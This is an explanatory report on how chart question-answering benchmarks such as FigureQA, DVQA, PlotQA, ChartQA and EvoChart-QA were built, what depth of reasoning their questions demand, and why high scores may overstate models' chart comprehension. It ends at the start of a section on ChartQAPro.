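# Why chart question-answering benchmarks fail to test deep reasoning

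## What chart questions ask and how deep they can go

Chart question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image of a chart. Most systems that attempt it today are multimodal models, which are AI models that take both images and text as input. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the task from answering questions about text or tables, because a chart represents data visually and draws a reader's attention to features such as trends and outliers. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task's practical value with an oncologist who uses survival curves to weigh treatments and a structural engineer who takes a design wind speed from a map. The numbers behind such decisions are typically not printed on the figure.

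### From an item to an ability

Researchers use a benchmark to measure how well a model does the task. A benchmark is a fixed collection of charts and questions with an answer key. Each item consists of one chart, one question and its correct answer. The test set consists of the items that researchers keep out of training and reserve for scoring. A model's accuracy is the percentage of test items it answers correctly, under the benchmark's rule for matching answers to the key.

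An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items, so many benchmarks include a human baseline. For the baseline in *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew 100 of the benchmark's 1,162 items, had three people answer each one independently, and scored the majority answer. The six participants were computer science researchers who had written questions for the benchmark, though none answered their own. This kind of baseline shows how well a small, practised panel does, which is probably better than an average newspaper reader would do.

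The questions in a chart benchmark stand in for a larger ability, and drawing conclusions about that ability from a score requires an argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, and its items as a sample from a much bigger set of possible items. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon. They reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, in which researchers report a result on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability. The same shortcut with charts is to assume that a model understands charts because it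 answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly.

### The charts

*A Theory of Graph Comprehension*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, describes what nearly all charts have in common. A chart contains marks, such as bars, lines, points or slices, whose visual dimensions (length, position, lightness, shape) vary with the values of some variables. Following the cartographer Jacques Bertin, Pinker says that a reader has to find out from the labels what the chart is about, work out which visual dimension represents which variable, and then use the marks to draw conclusions about the data.

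In a bar chart, the length of each bar represents a value, usually for a separate category. A line chart joins points whose height represents a value, most often over time. A pie chart divides a circle into slices sized by their share of the whole. A scatter plot places one dot per case according to two variables, and the pattern of dots shows how the variables are related. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (Tsai, Hahn and Siegler, 2026) reports that people compare individual values best with bar charts, trends with line charts and proportions with pie charts.

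Scientific and professional figures use less familiar encodings:

- A box plot draws a box around the middle half of a set of values, with a line at the median and "whiskers" that reach out towards the extremes.
- A heatmap is a grid in which the colour of each cell stands for a value, which the reader decodes with a colour scale.
- A contour map joins places of equal value with lines; for a place between two lines the reader has to interpolate.
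- A survival curve shows the share of a group of patients still alive as time passes, and steps down at each death.
- A multi-panel figure sets several charts in one image, so that the reader must often find the right panel before doing anything else.

The marks on a chart mean nothing without the words around them. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a curve whose vertical axis is labeled "Mean Correct". Changing the label to "Mean Incorrect" reverses the finding without changing the curve.

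### Five levels of depth

Benchmarks use different and partly incompatible categories for their questions. To compare them, this report uses its own scale, shown below, which ranks questions by depth, meaning how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Each question takes the level of the deepest step needed to answer it.

Take an invented line chart that follows the concentration of two drugs in the blood, in milligrams per litre, for eight hours after an injection. It has a legend, gridlines every 10 milligrams and no values printed on the lines. The data behind it, which the reader does not see, are these:

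| Hours after injection | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Drug B | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |

1. Structure: "How many lines does the chart contain?" Two. The reader counts marks and needs no value at all.
2. Value retrieval: "What is the concentration of drug A after four hours?" 20. The reader matches the name to a colour in the legend, finds 4 on the horizontal axis, goes up to the line of that colour and then across to the vertical axis.
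3. Calculation: "How far does drug B fall between hour 2 and hour 6?" 30. This takes two retrievals, 65 and 35, and a subtraction.
4. Visual inference: "Which drug leaves the blood at a constant rate?" Drug B, because its line is straight while the other flattens out. No single value settles the matter, since straightness is a property of the whole line.
5. Inference from domain knowledge: "Which drug has probably saturated the enzymes that break it down?" Drug B again. The reader needs the straight line and also a fact from pharmacology that the chart does not contain: enzymes working at full capacity clear the same amount every hour, however much of the drug is left.

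The shallower levels have a precedent in *PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019), which divides questions into structural understanding, data retrieval and reasoning, and counts both arithmetic and comparison as reasoning. Masry and colleagues instead separate data retrieval from "visual" questions, which refer to the colour, height or length of a mark, and from "compositional" questions, which need at least two mathematical or logical operations. They class "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" as visual. On the depth scale it is value retrieval, because identifying a bar by its colour instead of its name does not require deeper reasoning.

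Research on human readers has its own three-step scale, which *Curriculum-Based Measurement progress data* credits to Curcio and to Friel and colleagues. The steps are reading the data (extracting values), reading between the data (relating values to one another) and reading beyond the data (extrapolating or inferring from them). The third step comes closest to the two deepest levels here, but it mixes them, since a reader can extrapolate by extending a line with a ruler, without any knowledge of the subject.

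A question at the deepest level must require both the chart and outside knowledge. Masry and colleagues filtered out machine-generated questions such as "What province includes Cape Town?", which requires outside knowledge but no chart. Garre and colleagues allow questions that assume formulas and conventions a specialist would know, but not questions that someone could answer from the wording alone.

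The ranking is rough in places. *ChartProbe* (2026) includes "perception" questions that a reader can answer from the geometry of the bars without consulting an axis, such as whether the tallest bar is on the left or right of the chart. These questions require a visual comparison, but a shallow one. Calculation and visual inference are also different skills, and someone who can make visual inferences can't always do calculations.

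### Reading the print and reading the marks

Chart questions also differ in the kind of reasoning used to answer them. Tang and colleagues call reasoning visual when the inference comes more naturally from looking at the marks than from working in words. Their clearest example is seeing that two variables in a scatter plot are strongly correlated. Doing this in words would require extracting many values and computing an approximate correlation. They define textual reasoning as logic and arithmetic on information already in words or numbers, and they include simply reading text printed in the image.

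Reading the value of a pie slice labeled "37%" is a textual task, even though the label reaches the model as pixels. If a bar has no label, the reader must estimate its value by comparing its height with the axis, which is a visual task. Tang and colleagues call this narrower skill visual extraction.

Many questions fall between the textual and the visual. A reader can tell which of two bars is taller by looking, or by estimating both values and comparing them. One *ChartMuseum* question asks which US city has the highest ratio of rent to income, on a chart where a blue bar for rent overlaps an orange bar for income. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided rent by income for city after city and arrived at New York, with a ratio of 0.971. A person only has to notice that the blue bar almost completely covers New York's orange one. *ChartMuseum* therefore sorts questions into four classes: textual,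 visual, answerable either way, and requiring both.

This distinction applies at every level of depth. Suppose the drug chart had data labels, with each value printed next to its point. A model could then retrieve a value by copying it and answer the calculation question by subtracting one printed number from another. It could even answer the question about the constant rate with arithmetic, since drug B's labels drop by 15 every time. The correct answer is "drug B" whether or not the model uses the labels, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it did.

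### Depth is not difficulty

Depth is a property of the question, while difficulty depends on who is answering and how the figure looks. Counting lines is a shallow task, but many readers would get it wrong if forty thin lines crossed one another. *Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026), which presents a benchmark of multi-panel figures, labels each question's type and difficulty separately, and its hard questions include structural ones. A hard question might require the reader to use the legend from one panel to interpret the symbols in another. *ChartAgent* (2025) likewise rates a chart's visual complexity separately from the complexity of the reasoning a question needs. Chart type can't replace such ratings, since in *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a study of how complex people find visualizations, the ratings for different bar charts ranged from 1 to 10.

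For human readers, a deeper question can be easier than a shallower one. Pinker argues that people easily get information from a graph when it corresponds to a pattern the visual system picks out directly, and have more difficulty when they must search for it or infer it. People see at once that a line is straight or curved. Reading the exact value at one point takes more effort, and Pinker found that most people he asked could get it more easily from a table. If he is right, the visual inference about drug B should take a person less effort than reading its concentration at hour 6. Whether the same holds for a multimodal model needs to be tested, because Pinker's argument rests on facts about human vision.

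Questions of similar depth can also differ a good deal in difficulty. In *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* (Soler Wenglein, Heidenreich and Friederichs, 2025), 449 students answered an average of 87.7% of 13 questions correctly. For one question about reading beyond the data, they had to judge which treatment helped more from two line charts with no scale on their vertical axes. The correct answer, "can't say", was chosen by 48.3% of the students, far fewer than answered other questions in the same category correctly.

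A deep question can become easy if a model can answer it from memory. Suppose drug B in the invented chart were named "alcohol", the textbook example of a drug that saturates the enzymes that break it down. A model that knows enough pharmacology could then answer the deepest of the five questions without looking at the lines, using only the name in the legend, or the question itself if it lists the options.

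### What would count as comprehension

It is unclear how much a high score on a chart benchmark shows about deep comprehension, and tests for people have the same problem. Varona, Bonilla and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* that most such tests measure how well people read and interpret charts, through tasks such as retrieving values, making comparisons and finding correlations. In *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?*, Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores on one of these tests predict broader comprehension. Eighty people took a 12-question test and each described, in their own words and without prompting, what they understood from 16 real charts. The researchers graded how closely each description matched the message the chart's designer intended, and found no significant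 relation between these grades and the test scores (p = 0.58).

That result has limits. A reader may find something true and important in a chart even if its designer did not have it in mind, and a study of 80 people can miss a weak relation. The result is also not direct evidence about machines, which may fail in ways that people do not. But it is a reason not to assume that skill at answering set questions brings an understanding of the whole chart.

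A high score shows at least that a model can, by some means, answer similar questions about similar charts. Evidence of deep comprehension would have to come from deeper-level questions that the printed text, the wording of the question and the model's memory are together not enough to answer. The model's answer should also depend on what the marks look like. This is simple to check with the drug chart by swapping the two lines, leaving every word in place, and asking again which drug leaves the blood at a constant rate. A model that reads the lines will now name drug A, while one that relies on the word "alcohol" will give the same answer as before.

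## Generated charts with template questions: FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA

Computer programs generated both the charts and the questions in the first large chart benchmarks. Such a program starts with a table of numbers, which it passes to plotting software to draw the chart. It then writes questions by filling the blanks in fixed sentence patterns, called templates, with names from the table. Because the program has the numbers, it can compute the correct answer to each question.

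One PlotQA template generates questions about the difference between a series' values at two positions on the horizontal axis. The invented chart of two drugs has five measurement times, which make ten pairs for each drug, so this template produces 20 questions about it. A chart with four lines and twelve positions would give 264. A few dozen templates applied to a few hundred thousand charts therefore produce millions of questions.

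The same procedure limits the questions to those whose answers a program can compute from the data table or the drawing settings (whether the chart has gridlines, for example). A program can compute which country had the highest diesel price in 2008, but not why the price rose or whether the chart supports a claim in the article around it. Someone would have to write those answers by hand.

### FigureQA, DVQA and LEAF-QA

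*FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) has a training set of 100,000 generated charts with 1.3 million questions about them, plus validation and test sets. The charts are of five types: vertical bar, horizontal bar, line, dot-line (a discontinuous line chart) and pie. Some later comparison tables, including the one in *DCQA* (2023), list only four. The questions come from 15 templates, and every answer is yes or no. Each bar, line or slice is named after its colour, so a typical question is "Does Medium Seafoam intersect Light Gold?"

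Some of these questions are visual inferences on the depth scale, since they ask whether two lines cross or whether a line is the smoothest. Kahou and colleagues wanted models to answer by eye, as people often do, instead of first rebuilding the data table. But they still needed the table to produce the answers. To decide which line is roughest, their program computes the slope of each segment and adds up the changes from one segment to the next:

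roughness = |s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂| + … + |sₖ − sₖ₋₁|

Here s₁ to sₖ are the slopes of the line's k segments. With points one unit apart, a zigzag through the heights 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 scores 6, while a flat line with one spike, through 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, scores 8, though many people would call the zigzag rougher. Human annotators answered 91.21% of all questions correctly but agreed with the formula on only 78% to 80% of the smoothness questions, partly because they had trouble weighing the number of bumps against their size. A template can therefore ask about a line's shape only after someone has replaced the visual judgement with a calculation.

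Reddy, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) noticed in *FigureNet* that a model can answer FigureQA's questions about bar and pie charts without knowing the values. The questions ask only which elements are larger, smaller or in the middle, so the order of the elements by size is enough. Their network identifies the colour of each bar or slice, ranks the elements by size, and answers from the ranking.

DVQA contains only bar charts, but they vary more in appearance, and a model has to read their labels. In *DVQA*, Kafle, Price and colleagues (2018) generated 300,000 charts and about 3.5 million questions from 26 templates. They labeled the bars with common English nouns, which leads to questions that outside knowledge can't help answer, such as "How many units of the item branch were sold in the store sister?" Bars on a linear scale have whole-number values from 1 to 10, percentages come in steps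 of ten, and the benchmark has just 1,576 different answers.

Chaudhry, Shekhar and colleagues (2020) drew about 250,000 charts for *LEAF-QA* from public tables such as World Bank indicators and US census data. They added donut charts, box plots and scatter plots, and used Google Translate to produce three to ten wordings of each template. Their questions ask for labels, counts, chart types or yes/no answers, but never for a value read from an axis. The researchers also filled gaps in the tables with random numbers, so the data are not entirely real.

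*Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion* (Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019) introduced PReFIL, a fairly small neural network that outscored people on FigureQA. It correctly answered 92.79% of a set of FigureQA questions, against 91.21% for people. On DVQA it scored 96.5%, against 88.2% for people, when given the correct text of every label, and 80.0% when it used real text-recognition software. PReFIL was trained from scratch on only generated charts and template questions, so its scores cannot reflect any wider understanding of data.

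### Building PlotQA

Methani and colleagues wanted numbers and questions closer to those of real use. They built PlotQA in four steps:

1. They collected data from sources such as the World Bank and government sites, covering 841 indicators (rainfall, fertility rate, coal production) for 160 entities such as countries, cities and films.
2. They drew 224,377 plots from these data, about two-thirds of them bar charts and the rest line and dot-line plots. The software varied fonts, colours, markers, gridlines and the position of the legend.
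3. They showed 1,400 of the plots to five crowd workers each and paid them ten cents a question, with instructions to ask complex questions about several elements of the plot. This gave 7,000 questions.
4. They sorted these questions into 74 templates and filled the templates with names from the data. Annotators rephrased the results where necessary, since automatic filling produced phrases like "the race of the students(%) of Asian".

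PlotQA has 28,952,641 questions, about 129 for each plot. Methani and colleagues sort them into nine cells by question type and answer type. A "fixed vocabulary" answer comes from a short list of possible answers. An "open vocabulary" answer can be any number or name, and is typically a decimal that the reader has to estimate or compute. The table shows an example for each cell, some reworded for length, with the accuracy of people and of the researchers' model.

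| Question type | Answer type | Example | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Yes/no | Does the graph contain grids? | 100% | 91% |
| Structure | Fixed | How are the legend labels stacked? | 99% | 67% |
| Structure | Open | (none) | – | – |
| Retrieval | Yes/no | Does the diesel price in Barbados rise every year? | 100% | 97% |
| Retrieval | Fixed | What is the title of the X-axis? | 83% | 23% |
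| Retrieval | Open | What was the diesel price in Lebanon in 2008? | 88% | 57% |
| Reasoning | Yes/no | Did the price differ more between 2002 and 2004 in Angola than in Lebanon? | 77% | 63% |
| Reasoning | Fixed | In how many years was the diesel price above 0.6? | 60% | 8% |
| Reasoning | Open | What is the ratio of Lebanon's price in 2010 to its price in 2014? | 58% | 15% |

### What PlotQA counts as reasoning

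About 16.6 million of PlotQA's 20.2 million training questions (82%) are labeled "reasoning". A plot has at most 12 x-axis positions and four legend entries, so each of these questions concerns at most 48 values.

Of the 37 reasoning templates, eight ask for the highest or lowest value, or where it occurs. Nine ask for a difference, five for a sum, average or median, four for a count and two for a ratio. The other nine are yes/no questions that compare such quantities, such as whether two neighbouring values add up to more than the maximum. None of the templates goes beyond calculation on the depth scale, and a reader can often find the highest bar without calculating anything.

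Some of the calculations are long. To count the years in which a country was above its own average, a reader may have to estimate twelve values, average them and compare each one with the average. Human scores of around 60% show that such questions are hard, but Methani and colleagues attribute most human errors to difficulty reading values off the plot precisely enough, which is not a test of deep reasoning.

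PlotQA's few deeper questions are in the other two categories. One "data retrieval" template asks whether a quantity rises steadily over the years, and another asks whether one series stays above a second throughout. A "structure" template asks how many lines intersect. All three concern the course of whole lines, so they come closer to visual inference than most of PlotQA's "reasoning" questions. But they are rare, and no PlotQA template requires domain knowledge. *DCQA* also criticises PlotQA for having too few questions about visual features such as colour and shape.

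### Answering from the table alone

A question that a program has generated from a table can usually be converted back into a table query. *Chart Question Answering* (2022), a survey, gives the example "How many students achieved over 90%?" for a bar chart of grades. A system can answer it by filtering the rows of the data table and counting those that remain.

PlotQA's own model uses a classifier to send simple questions to a network that picks an answer from a fixed list, and the others through a four-stage pipeline. One of PlotQA's worked examples pairs a bar chart of indoor and outdoor user ratings for four mobile operators with the question "What is the difference between the highest and lowest outdoor user rating?"

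1. An object detector draws a box around each bar, axis label and legend entry.
2. Text-recognition software reads the words and numbers inside the boxes.
3. The pipeline matches each bar to the nearest operator name and, by its colour, to a legend entry. It estimates the bar's value by interpolating between the axis numbers just above and below its end, and enters the value in a table.
4. A query engine translates the question into an operation on the table. Here the operation is the maximum of the outdoor column minus its minimum.

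These are the true ratings and the ones the pipeline recovered:

| Operator | Indoor, true | Indoor, recovered | Outdoor, true | Outdoor, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Airtel | 3.62 | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.40 |
| Vodafone | 3.73 | 4.0 | 3.51 | 3.35 |
| Reliance | 3.57 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 3.40 |

The correct answer is 3.51 − 3.38 = 0.13. The pipeline answered 3.45 − 3.35 = 0.10 because it had misread Vodafone's outdoor rating, the highest in the column, as the lowest. The query was right and would have given 0.13 on the true table. Once the table has been extracted, the image is no longer needed, and someone with only the table could answer just as well.

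Two wrong readings can also produce an answer that counts as correct. Vodafone's two ratings add up to 7.24, and the pipeline's readings of them add up to 7.35, which is within the 5% margin that PlotQA allows for numerical answers. Another question asked for the ratio of Airtel's indoor rating to Vodafone's outdoor rating. The pipeline returned 3.35, the value of a single table cell, because the query engine misinterpreted the question, an error unrelated to reading the chart.

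The tables behind charts can also be rebuilt from answers to template questions. In their 2019 paper, Kafle and colleagues did this for DVQA by asking PReFIL a series of such questions, such as how many bars there are, what the first one's label is, and what its value is. With perfect text recognition, this recovered about 91% of the tables' contents. Taken together, the template questions ask for little more than what is in the table.

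To rebuild the table, a model still has to measure marks against an axis, at least when the values are not printed on the chart. A high score on PlotQA is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can do this and do arithmetic with the results, but it is weak evidence of visual inference, because a model can get the same score by converting everything to numbers first.

### The case for generated charts

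Generating charts from known data lets researchers determine the correct answers exactly. Charts taken from documents usually come without the underlying numbers, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out, so someone has to estimate the answers. Generating a chart also provides the position of every bar and label, which helps in training a system like PlotQA's detector.

Generating charts also lets researchers change one thing at a time. For each chart type, Kahou and colleagues used half of their colours in training and the other half in the main test. Their best network scored 72.40% on this test and 76.52% on charts in the familiar colours, so part of its accuracy depended on the colours it had seen. They also balanced the yes and no answers to each template, and a network that received only the questions scored 50.01%, no better than chance.

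They also argued that real images mix visual reasoning with common sense, while artificial images let researchers study visual reasoning in isolation. This is sensible for an experiment on visual reasoning, but it means these benchmarks excluded inference from domain knowledge by design.

PlotQA's main advance was in its answers. It has 5.7 million different answers, and *GoT-CQA* (2024) credits it as the first dataset to require numbers that do not appear in the chart. Most earlier models picked an answer from a fixed list or copied text from the image, and neither method can produce the average of three bars. When Methani and colleagues tested two such models, BAN and LoRRA, both got less than 0.1% of the questions right.

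It is less clear how much of this carries over to real charts. In the original DVQA study, Kafle and colleagues tested several of their models on more than 500 structure questions about bar charts from the internet. The models scored about 59%, 15 points better than a model that saw only the question, so there was some transfer, though only on the shallowest kind of question. Masry and colleagues later found that PlotQA's data extraction method was too specific to its generated plots to work well on real ones, so they replaced it with their own when they tested the rest of the pipeline.

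### PlotQA scores in 2019 and 2026

Methani and colleagues' model answered 22.52% of PlotQA's test questions correctly, compared with 80.47% for their human baseline. But the people answered a sample of 5,860 questions, and their accuracy in the individual cells of the results table implies that the sample had a much smaller share of reasoning questions than the full test set. Weighted by the full test set's mix of questions, human accuracy falls to about 64%, which narrows the gap.

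Both figures are now out of date. According to *GoT-CQA*, a later model called CRCT achieved outstanding results on PlotQA. *RealCQA* (2023) reports that CRCT's developers argued that earlier methods had reached saturation because the common datasets were biased and too simple. Templates are now also used in training. *Synthesize Step-by-Step* (2024), which generates training questions for chart models, lists very similar templates for averages, differences and ratios.

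*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested how well six multimodal models could extract the numbers from 529 PlotQA plots, mostly horizontal bar charts, and not how well they answered the questions. The score combined the share of true values a model recovered with the share of its extracted values that were correct, allowing a 5% error. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.0%, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 56.7%. DePlot, a small 2023 model that only converts charts to tables, scored 87.0%.

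These scores are generous, since a correct number counted even if the model assigned it to the wrong series. With a 1% margin instead of 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell to 74.8%. DePlot had the advantage of training on other PlotQA charts, and Carstensen notes that the numbers behind a test chart may also appear in a training chart. Even so, the strongest models of spring 2026 could recover most of the values in these plots. Once a model has the values, the questions that PlotQA labels reasoning require only arithmetic on at most 48 numbers.

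## Charts from websites: ChartQA, EvoChart-QA and ChartQAPro

In 2022, ChartQA used charts from websites and many questions written by people, whereas earlier benchmarks had used generated plots and fixed sentence patterns. This made the charts and questions more realistic, but the answers to the human-written questions were less certain because they came from people reading the charts rather than from a program.

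### ChartQA's charts and the questions people wrote

Masry and colleagues collected ChartQA's charts from four websites: Statista, a commercial statistics platform; the Pew Research Center, which studies public opinion and social trends; Our World in Data, which covers global issues; and the OECD, an international organisation that publishes data for policymakers. People wrote 9,608 questions about 4,804 of the charts, two for each. A language model wrote another 23,111 questions about 17,141 charts, some of which also have human-written questions. The test set has 1,250 human-written and 1,250 model-written questions, and *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) reports that it contains 1,509 different charts.

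Only three types of chart appear. Their shares, computed from the published counts, are:

| Part of ChartQA | Bar | Line | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Machine-generated questions | 89% | 10% | 1% |

All the charts in the machine-generated part and about half of those in the human-written part come from Statista. A model that has learned to read Statista's bar charts is therefore well prepared for much of the test.

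The question writers were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For 60 cents, a worker answered two questions from other workers and wrote two new ones, with answers. The instructions asked for questions that needed at least two operations or that referred to how a mark looked. Masry and colleagues accepted an answer if two workers gave exactly the same answer, and otherwise chose the correct one themselves.

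The workers' answers matched exactly for 61% of the questions. In a sample of 500 that the researchers checked by hand, agreement rose to 79% once they ignored typos and differences such as "3$" and "3 dollars". ChartQA has no human baseline, so this agreement rate is the closest guide to how well people do. If the workers erred independently and never made the same mistake, each would have been right about 89% of the time, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.79.

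The researchers also made sure the workers could see the data labels, so that they could do the arithmetic accurately. As a result, a model can often answer the workers' questions from the printed numbers. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* later tested how much models rely on these labels by removing them from most of the test charts.

Masry and colleagues sorted 300 randomly chosen human-written questions into four types. The last column shows where each type falls on the depth scale.

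| Type | Share | Example | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 13.0% | What share of men think Valentine's Day is overrated? | Value retrieval |
| Visual | 10.7% | What is the peak value of the orange line? | Value retrieval |
| Compositional | 43.0% | In how many years was the poverty rate above 11%? | Calculation |
| Visual and compositional | 33.3% | Which opinion differs most between the second and third age groups from the left? | Calculation |

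About 76% of the sample needed at least two operations, so most of the human-written questions require more than looking up a number. But few require more than calculation. Of the 132 questions that referred to a mark's appearance, 45% mentioned colour and 40% length, as in "green line" or "tallest bar". Such phrases usually just identify a mark and don't call for deeper reasoning. None of the researchers' categories of visual reference covers the shape of a line or the pattern formed by many points.

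Some of the calculation questions can also be answered by eye. One, about a chart with two lines, asks in which year opinions about Brazil's economy diverged most. Masry and colleagues describe the solution as subtracting one value from the other for every year, but a person can also look for the widest gap between the lines. If the values are printed on the chart, a model can do the subtractions without using the gap.

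### ChartQA's machine-generated half

Statista publishes a short human-written summary with each chart. Masry and colleagues used these summaries to generate questions with T5, a language model that processes only text:

1. One version of T5 reads the summary and picks out words or numbers that could serve as answers.
2. A second version receives one of these answers together with the summary, and writes a question to fit.
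3. A filter looks for the answer in the chart's data table and drops the question if the answer is not there.
4. The researchers go through the test questions by hand and remove any that are still invalid.

One summary, for example, gives Portugal's population in 2020 as about 10.29 million. T5 turned this into the question "In what year did Portugal's population reach 10.29 million?", with the answer 2020. Neither version of T5 takes the chart as input, so the questions can only be about what the summary mentions.

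The filter limits the questions further, so the correct answer is almost always a value or label already in the table. Suppose a summary said that a country's population had fallen by 300,000 since 2016. T5 could turn this into a question about the size of the fall, but the filter would normally drop it because the table lists populations, not the differences between them. A question with a calculated answer can pass only if that answer happens to equal one of the table's entries.

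The filter restricts the answers more than the reasoning needed to reach them. A question about tourism in Latvia asks "Since what year has there been an increasing trend in arrivals?" The answer, 2009, is a label on the axis, but finding it requires following the data over several years. Another asks for the second most common cause of death among US state prisoners, which requires ranking the causes. But these questions are exceptions. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests models on degraded chart images, finds that the machine-generated questions are generally easier and often ask for a specific value printed in the chart, while the human-written ones need more arithmetic. The paper wrongly calls the machine-generated questions template-based.

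The filter also misses some bad questions. When Masry and colleagues checked 1,250 question-answer pairs that had passed it, 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct. The survey *Chart Question Answering*, which two of ChartQA's developers co-wrote, acknowledges that some of the generated questions are unanswerable and that the set lacks questions that refer to visual elements.

The scores published with the benchmark clearly show the difference between its halves. VisionTaPas, one of the researchers' own models, extracts a data table from the chart and combines it with features of the image. VL-T5 does the same with a different language model.

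| Model | Human-written half | Machine-generated half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | 29.6% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| VL-T5 | 26.2% | 56.9% | 41.6% |
| VL-T5, first trained on PlotQA | 40.1% | 63.6% | 51.8% |

PReFIL, the network that had outscored people on FigureQA, scored only 4.8% overall on ChartQA because it chooses from a fixed list of answers. Training on generated plots also worked less well than training on real charts. VisionTaPas scored 45.5% on ChartQA, but only 32.0% when it was trained on PlotQA alone.

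Reading the charts was part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave VisionTaPas the correct data tables, its overall score rose from 45.5% to 61.8%. In a sample of 200 human-written questions, it correctly answered 60% of the 30 plain retrieval questions but only 16% of the 37 that identified a mark by its appearance. These groups are small, but a phrase like "the orange line" seems to have made an otherwise shallow question much harder for a system that worked mainly from a table.

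### EvoChart-QA

By 2024, several models scored above 80% on ChartQA. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) argued in *EvoChart* that these scores overstated what the models understood. They wrote 103 basic questions about charts from ChartQA's training set and gave them to four models. GPT-4o, which had scored 85.7% on ChartQA, answered 45.8% correctly. TinyChart, a small model specialised in charts, fell from 83.6% to 45.8%, and Phi-3-Vision, a small general model, fell from 81.4% to 52.6%.

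Drops of this size are too large to be due to chance, even with only 103 questions, but their cause is less clear. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can correctly answer a question like "What is the difference between Bad and Good in 2015?" without explicitly identifying the two values. That may happen occasionally, but it seems unlikely that a model could regularly produce the correct difference without having the values in some form. The experiment also has no human baseline to show how clear the new questions were.

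Later evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Chartographer* (2026), when proprietary models answered a question about a ChartQA chart correctly, they also answered correctly on altered versions of the chart about 93% of the time on average.

Huang and colleagues built EvoChart-QA by crawling 1,000 charts from 140 websites and discarding those that were damaged or ambiguous. They report that 625 charts remained where they describe this process, but give the number as 650 in the abstract and introduction. With 625 charts, the 1,250 questions come to exactly two per chart. The benchmark covers bar, line, pie and scatter charts, and experts wrote the questions.

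The questions deliberately avoid arithmetic. *Direct retrieval* questions ask for a label, a value or a visual feature, such as the value of the green dashed line in 2015. *Complex retrieval* questions describe the target in several steps, such as which country's GDP appears in the third bar to the left of the longest red bar. The reader has to find the red bars, compare their lengths, count three places to the left and read a label. Each question is marked as requiring either an exact answer or one within 5%.

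Huang and colleagues call the multi-step questions visual reasoning, and answering them does require attention to the marks. On the depth scale they are still mostly value retrieval, because the reader only has to search carefully for the right mark and read off a label or number, without drawing a conclusion from the chart.

Even so, they were hard for the 2024 models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The way the two sub-scores combine suggests that about three-quarters of the questions are direct.

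| Model | Direct | Complex | EvoChart-QA overall | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 39.1 | 49.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44.8 | 27.2 | 40.3 | 62.3 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 44.6 | 24.7 | 39.5 | 81.4 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 83.6 |
| ChartAst-S | 13.7 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 79.9 |
| EvoChart-4B | 61.3 | 33.1 | 54.2 | 81.5 |

TinyChart beat GPT-4 Turbo by 21 points on ChartQA but lost to it by 15 points on EvoChart-QA, so a high ChartQA score was a poor guide to how well a specialised model would read charts from other websites. Accuracy also varied with chart type. On scatter plots, GPT-4o answered 56.3% of the direct questions correctly, but only 23.9% of the complex ones. The paper reports identical scores for two Gemini models on bar, pie and scatter charts, probably because of a copying error, so its figures for both models are best ignored.

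Huang and colleagues trained the last model in the table, EvoChart-4B, with a method they present in the same paper. The method is separate from the benchmark, although the two share the name EvoChart. It starts with Phi-3-Vision and 25,000 pieces of chart code written by GPT-4. A program uses the code to draw charts in random styles, and the current version of the model answers simple questions about each chart. If it does much better than in the previous round, the program makes the chart harder, for instance by adding series. If it does much worse, the program drops the chart as probably faulty. The model then trains on template questions about the remaining charts, and the cycle runs three times.

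This training raised the model's score on EvoChart-QA from 39.5% to 54.2%, the highest score in the paper. Without the step that alters and drops charts, it reached 49.0%. Its lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from direct retrieval, the skill its templates train. Many of those templates ask for the value of a line or bar given its colour or style, much as the benchmark does. The result is good evidence that generated charts can teach a model to read real ones, but weaker evidence that EvoChart-4B understands charts better than GPT-4o.

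Very low scores on EvoChart-QA also need caution. According to *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, rose from 1.0% to 47.4% on the benchmark after an automated search rewrote the program that prompts the model and extracts its answers. In many cases the model had found the right answer but had given it in a form that the scoring program could not grade. A similar problem may have affected the original results, in which the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 scored 7.6% and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 23.7%. The larger version would normally score higher if the benchmark measured only comprehension.

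### ChartQAPro

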